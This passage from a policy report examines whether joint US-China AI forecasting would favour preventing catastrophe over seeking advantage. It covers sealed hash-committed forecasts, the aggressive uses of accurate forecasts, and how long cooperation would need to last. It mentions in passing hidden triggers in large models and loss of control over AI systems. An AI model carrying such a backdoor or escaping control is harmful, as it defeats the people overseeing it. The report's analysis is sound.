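Officers working together could question a forecast in ways that two governments exchanging numbers cannot. They might know that an unusual troop movement is an annual exercise, or that the document behind a frightening forecast is a known fake. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a similar division of labor between people and AI for national warning systems. AI could compare the infrared signature of a launch with those of known missiles, or notice that a sensor was behaving oddly, but it may lack the political context to judge whether the launch is a threat.

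Software that recognized faulty equipment would have been useful in June 1980, when a bad chip made American warning screens show a Soviet missile attack that wasn't happening. But the officers on duty caught the error by comparing independent sources, and a joint staff that relied on a single AI system could lose that check.

In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026), a retired US Air Force general, has a similar worry about AI within one country. Shanahan thinks the largest nuclear danger from AI may be its effect on "what commanders believe to be true", rather than direct authority over weapons. People tend to trust a machine's output too much. In a joint center, an American and a Chinese officer might each accept a forecast partly because the other had.

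The staff could reduce this risk by writing down their own probabilities before looking at the system's. They would still reveal a good deal to each other through the questions they asked it. An American who asked three times about one Chinese submarine base would show the Chinese officer at the next desk that the United States was interested in it. The trade-off between transparency and security that limited the Joint Data Exchange Center would apply to questions as well as sensor data.

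### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that don't

The simplest safeguard is to commit to a forecast before revealing it. Each government writes its probability in a file and runs the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code. They exchange the codes first and the files afterwards. If either side has changed its forecast in the meantime, its file will no longer produce the code it sent. Each file must also contain a long random string. Otherwise the other side could calculate the codes for every probability from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.

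This technique is old and inexpensive, and it would stop one government from copying the other's forecast or rewriting its own after the event. Forecasting tournaments already use related methods. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots couldn't copy them, and *Foresight Arena* uses a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. None of these methods ensures honesty, because a government can just as easily commit to a number it doesn't believe.

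Researchers also have working versions of several other checks: swapping country names, repeating questions, asking in more than one language and combining dissimilar models. They developed these to study commercial models, so rivals would have to adapt them. Abboud and colleagues, for example, could test an AI judge for bias by hiding the countries' names from it. An AI forecaster would need the names, because the chance of a war depends on which countries are involved.

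The other parts of such a system are further off. The idea of two rival governments training a model together is this report's own and has no precedent. Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted data, which could in principle let a third party answer a question without reading it, but this takes far more computation than an ordinary query. No existing test can guarantee that a large model contains no hidden trigger.

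Exchanging sealed national forecasts would be the easiest of the four arrangements to start, because it needs no shared computers, no agreement on a model and no access to anyone's intelligence. The two governments could begin with twenty questions a month about third countries, epidemics and AI incidents, and run an open-weight model on the same questions for comparison. After two years each would have 480 scored forecasts from the other, enough to check whether events the other side rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time.

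## Would joint AI forecasting favor preventing catastrophe over seeking advantage?

If the United States and China exchanged sealed forecasts for two years and came to trust each other's numbers, both governments would be better at anticipating trouble and might avoid more of it. But generals who could forecast the other side's troubles would also have a better idea of when to attack.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes risks from both poor and good understanding. A state that understands its surroundings poorly may strike first out of fear, or grow complacent and let a rival surprise it. A state that understands them well may become adventurous because it is confident of winning. A state is also in more danger if its rival has learned where its defenses are weak. Better forecasts could therefore make war more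 or less likely, depending on what they cover and who receives them.

### Who gains from a correct forecast

The table sorts forecasts by who would mainly gain if they were right. Almost any of them has some hostile use.

| Subject of the forecast | Who mainly gains | Use in preventing harm | Use to an aggressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident or false alarm | Both sides | Crews can expect the fault and distrust the alarm | A real attack would look like the expected false alarm |
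| A pandemic | Both sides | Hospitals and vaccine makers can start early | Attacking when the rival is short of healthy troops |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Both sides | Developers can isolate the system | Learning how advanced the rival's AI is |
| An attack by a third party | Both sides | Both can guard the target and avoid blaming each other | Standing aside while the attack weakens the rival |
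| A rival's weak points | One side | The rival can repair them, if it sees the forecast | Choosing targets |
| The likely winner of a war | One side | Both may accept terms that reflect the odds | The favorite can demand more, or attack |
| A closing window, a date after which one side will be too weak to win | One side | Time to negotiate | Attacking before the date |

A forecast of who would win a war mainly serves the stronger side, but in Fearon's theory it can also help the two sides find a settlement. A forecast that one side will soon lose its advantage is more dangerous, because agreeing on it does not remove that side's motive for a preventive war.

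Pruet and colleagues give an example of a closing window in AI. The leading country can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the trailing country can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI program. If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, the trailing country loses little by waiting. If AI improves in sudden jumps, the trailing country may expect to suffer more from waiting than from attacking. A joint forecast of gradual progress would therefore calm the trailing country, while a joint forecast of a jump would alarm it. The two governments would have to agree to make the forecast before knowing which result it would give.

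### How one forecast can change sides

Suppose a joint system predicts that a severe solar storm will disturb radars in the far north next week. Both sides benefit, because officers who expect interference are less likely to mistake it for the jamming that might precede an attack. Then the system issues a more specific forecast, giving a 60% chance that the storm will blind one country's northern radars for six hours.

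Fearon's $100 example shows how a forecast could make war the better choice. Two players have split the money evenly, and a war would cost each of them $20. Suppose an attacker has to commit its forces before the storm arrives, and wins 75% of the time if the storm blinds the other side's radars and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of blind radars, the attacker's chance of winning is 65%, so attacking is worth $45 and keeping the peace is worth $50. If the forecast rises to 90%, attacking is worth $52.50. The attacker does better by going to war whenever the forecast is above 80%.

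In this example, neither country's forces have changed. The forecasters have only become more certain, which is normally what people want from them. But a $20 cost is realistic for a limited conventional war. In a nuclear war, each side would probably lose more than everything in dispute was worth, so no forecast would make an attack worthwhile unless a leader thought the storm would also prevent retaliation.

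The threatened country would see the joint forecast too. It could move aircraft or send submarines to sea before the storm, which would remove the attacker's advantage and make the forecast useful to both sides again. But those movements could look like preparations for its own attack, so it should announce them first.

### Reasons to expect a tilt toward prevention

Governments will use AI to forecast each other's behavior whether or not they share anything. A joint system would favor prevention if it helped them avoid disasters more than it helped them exploit each other.

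One reason to expect joint forecasting to favor preventing catastrophe is that both states have to approve the questions. Neither would agree to ask where its own air defenses are weakest, so most forecasts that help only one side would be excluded. The negotiators of the Joint Data Exchange Center used their vetoes similarly when they agreed to report launches without identifying the sensors that detected them.

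A veto over questions would also remove some that matter for prevention, such as whether one side's warning satellites are failing. And it can't ensure that the answers to the remaining questions will be harmless, as the American and Russian quarrel over Iran's missiles showed. Rivals could avoid some of this trouble by leaving forecasts of their relative power off the list.

A second reason is that each government would know the other had seen the same warning. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that trusted AI systems with strong track records could "help to align expectations between parties". Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) adds that when many people can get similar analyses, it is harder for anyone to manipulate the story or exploit what others don't know. Forethought does not apply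 either idea to a system that rival states run together, but the Sinai Field Mission reported to Egypt and Israel at the same time, which offers some support for doing so.

Shared knowledge helps less when one side has already decided to attack, as Russia had in early 2022. It can even do harm when the forecast concerns one side's weakness, because a country about to lose its radars would be more nervous if it knew its rival had seen the forecast too.

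A leader who ignored a joint warning might have to explain why. The head of Russia's FSB had to do so after the Crocus City Hall attack, but only because the American warning had become public. If a forecast stayed secret, officials could ignore it without explanation. The two governments could agree to publish all their forecasts after a year, which would encourage officials to record what they did about each one. It would also tempt them to react to every threat, however unlikely, to protect themselves.

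### Differential technology development

Another way to favor prevention is to choose which technologies to develop first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it, much as governments have promoted low-emission technology to limit climate change. This works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. Their proposal doesn't require rivals to run anything jointly.

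Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, similarly argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that bringing all progress forward does harm if it also brings forward the end of humanity. He thinks work on progress is most likely to be as valuable as reducing risk when it advances some areas relative to others.

Forethought applies the idea to AI and includes forecasting tools among the applications worth speeding up. It argues that even a few months can matter if they mean a protection is ready before the danger arrives. Anyone can speed up a useful tool alone, but delaying a harmful one usually requires agreement. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also warns that coordinating to delay dangerous technologies may be hard.

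This approach is hard to apply to forecasting because the same model can estimate the chance of an epidemic and the chance that a rival's air defenses will fail. Nobody knows how to build the first ability without the second. The philosopher David Thorstad describes a similar problem in *High risk, low reward*. A system for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but leading writers on catastrophic risk oppose developing one because they think people would be more likely to send an asteroid toward the Earth, through mining or military use, than to turn one away.

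Governments can selectively advance only what surrounds the model, including agreed questions, scored forecasting records and staff who know their counterparts. These are much more useful for joint prevention than for planning an attack. The Group of Scientific Experts did the same kind of preparation for the test-ban treaty.

The preparation also has to reach the people who would act on a warning. Norway's 1995 launch notice, for example, apparently never reached the radar crew. Moulange makes the same point about defensive technology in general in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, and wants funders to plan in advance how defenders will get and use the technology.

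### Reasons to doubt it

Each government would probably keep its best models and most of its intelligence for itself. Forethought warns that if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest actors could use their better forecasts to outmaneuver everyone else. Governments might then use a joint system to forecast epidemics while one of them used a stronger private system to help plan a war. A similar division existed in 2009, when the joint report on Iran used only open sources and the US government already knew about the plant near Qom.

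But the private systems will exist anyway, so they count against joint forecasting only if the joint work makes them more dangerous. It might in one respect, because two years of scored forecasts would show each side where the other tends to be wrong. If one government regularly underestimated the chance of sudden troop movements, its rival would learn what kind of surprise was likely to succeed. This is a good reason to limit the exchange to dangers that neither side controls.

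Either side could also use a joint center for spying or deception. This fear is reasonable, since the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible remedy, in which an AI auditor examines one party's secrets, reports only its conclusions to the other, and then deletes the data. A neutral AI mediator could also hear from both sides in confidence. Forethought accepts that parties would still sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not available today. It also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. Given these limits, it is safer for rivals to share very little for now.

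Secrets may become harder to keep even if rivals share nothing. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could infer protected information from unprotected information and, in the extreme case, approximate what ministers said in private without spying or leaks. If so, a government would lose less by sharing a forecast, because its rival might have worked out the same thing alone. But the rival's AI could also use each shared number to infer other secrets.

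A joint forecast could also give false reassurance, as Steinbruner feared the Joint Data Exchange Center might. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping their own forecasters and remembering that unlikely events happen. These precautions are simple, but governments could easily neglect them after several quiet years.

Military organizations may also be readier to believe good news than warnings. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) traces American optimism about new weapons partly to psychological habits, such as looking for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The US military's "can-do" culture also contributes, as do program managers who overstate what a project will achieve to win funding. Lin is writing about technology, but the same habits could lead officers to accept a forecast of victory and explain away a forecast of disaster. Russia's leaders made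 a similar mistake before their war with Japan in 1904.

A public scoring record might make it a little easier for a junior analyst to disagree with a general. The analyst could point out that the system's last fifty warnings were well calibrated instead of challenging the general's judgment directly. But joint scores would come mostly from forecasts about epidemics and third countries, so the general could reply that they don't apply to this war.

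A reckless leader can dismiss any forecast, as Putin dismissed the Western warnings before the attack on Crocus City Hall. No design prevents this, and joint forecasting would most help leaders who are frightened or misinformed, as the Soviet leadership was in 1983.

The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who recognize a risk of human extinction become more impatient. Someone who may die young can still invest in the future for the sake of children, but extinction would kill the children too. The greater the threat, the less reason people have to pay for a distant benefit, even when that benefit is avoiding extinction. If this is right, a joint system that announced a high risk of catastrophe could make governments less willing to spend money on preventing one.

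No one has shown that the 1980s forecasts of nuclear winter had such an effect on Reagan or Gorbachev. Growiec and Prettner's reasoning also fits investments with slow benefits better than those with quick ones. Correcting a false alarm protects everyone the same day, so an impatient leader has as much reason to do it as a patient one.

The case that joint AI forecasting would favor preventing catastrophe over seeking advantage is strongest if the system answers only a short list of questions about hazards that neither government controls. A system that answered any question from either side would probably help people plan attacks at least as much as it helped people prevent them.

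### Would any gain last?

The recent record of cooperation is discouraging. *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, finds that the institutions and treaties for managing nuclear dangers are weakening. Russia, for example, stopped providing New START notifications in 2023. Perry World House accepts that rapid technological change and the role of private companies could make agreements about AI more uncertain and temporary. But it also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to those of a secret weapons program.

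Developers replace their AI models so often that by the time two governments had 480 scored forecasts from each other, the models behind the early ones would be out of date. Officials would keep what they had learned about writing questions and handling disagreements, but they would have to test each new model.

To see how much permanence matters, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% every year. The chance of at least one in a century is

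1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.1%

Now suppose a joint system cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, to 0.18%. If the cut is permanent, the risk over the century falls by about 1.7 percentage points, to 1 − 0.9982¹⁰⁰. If the arrangement collapses after 20 years and the old risk returns, the century's risk is 1 − 0.9982²⁰ × 0.998⁸⁰, which is only about 0.3 points lower than before. (The size of the cut is invented, since nobody has measured how much any warning center has reduced the risk of war.)

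The result is very different if the danger is concentrated in the near future. In the second row of the table, the assumed yearly risk is 1% for 20 years and zero after that.

| Yearly risk without the joint system | Risk over the century | Fall if the cut lasts 20 years | Fall if the cut is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% in every year | 18.1% | 0.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 1% for 20 years, then zero | 18.2% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

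The total danger is almost the same in both rows, but in the second row a 20-year arrangement achieves about five times as much as in the first, and making it permanent adds nothing. So whether a temporary arrangement is enough depends on whether the world is going through a temporary period of high risk.

### The debate over a time of perils

Ord and Thorstad disagree about this for existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or its long-term potential. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but thinks humanity could reach "existential security". *What is existential security?* quotes his definition, a place where the risk "is low and stays low".

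Ord gives an example of why existential risk has to stay low. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last only about 100 more centuries on average, but if it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks this steady fall may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some measures, such as founding institutions to manage these risks, also reduce the danger in many later periods.

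The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad judged it probably false. New technology created the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful, so anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting with more unity. Thorstad replies that if a nation with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone equally, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That increase is large, but far smaller than the hypothesis requires.

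In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century of human existence, whether the risk started high or low. Removing the risk entirely for several centuries is worth only that many centuries, because the risk then returns.

Reducing risk is worth far more if the dangerous period is short. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, because survivors can expect a very long future. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not reach safety anyway. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend almost anything on surviving if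 the danger lasts a weekend, but to enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

Thorstad deliberately leaves AI out of this argument, although AI is the most likely reason for a short period of danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that humanity may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once, because either such AI is impossible or people build it and find out whether they survive. A benign superintelligence might also remove other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise treats AI as a "step risk", which comes with a single transition, rather than a "state risk", which continues as long as some condition lasts.

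This distinction suggests that some parts of a joint system need to last longer than others. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as the arsenals exist, so a warning arrangement that collapses after 20 years leaves most of the danger in place. For a dangerous transition to advanced AI, 20 years of cooperation at the right time might be enough. A temporary arrangement could also give states time to build a permanent one. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) similarly argues for expanding a technology slowly, because laws and safety research take time and harms may be harder to reduce once the technology is widely used.

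Thorstad argues against treating extinction prevention as overwhelmingly more important than everything else, but he accepts that it may still be valuable. Even in his simplest model, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth for 20 years is worth two years of human existence. With about eight billion people alive, that is 16 billion years of life, an excellent return on the money spent on a small forecasting office if the office really did cut the risk by that much.
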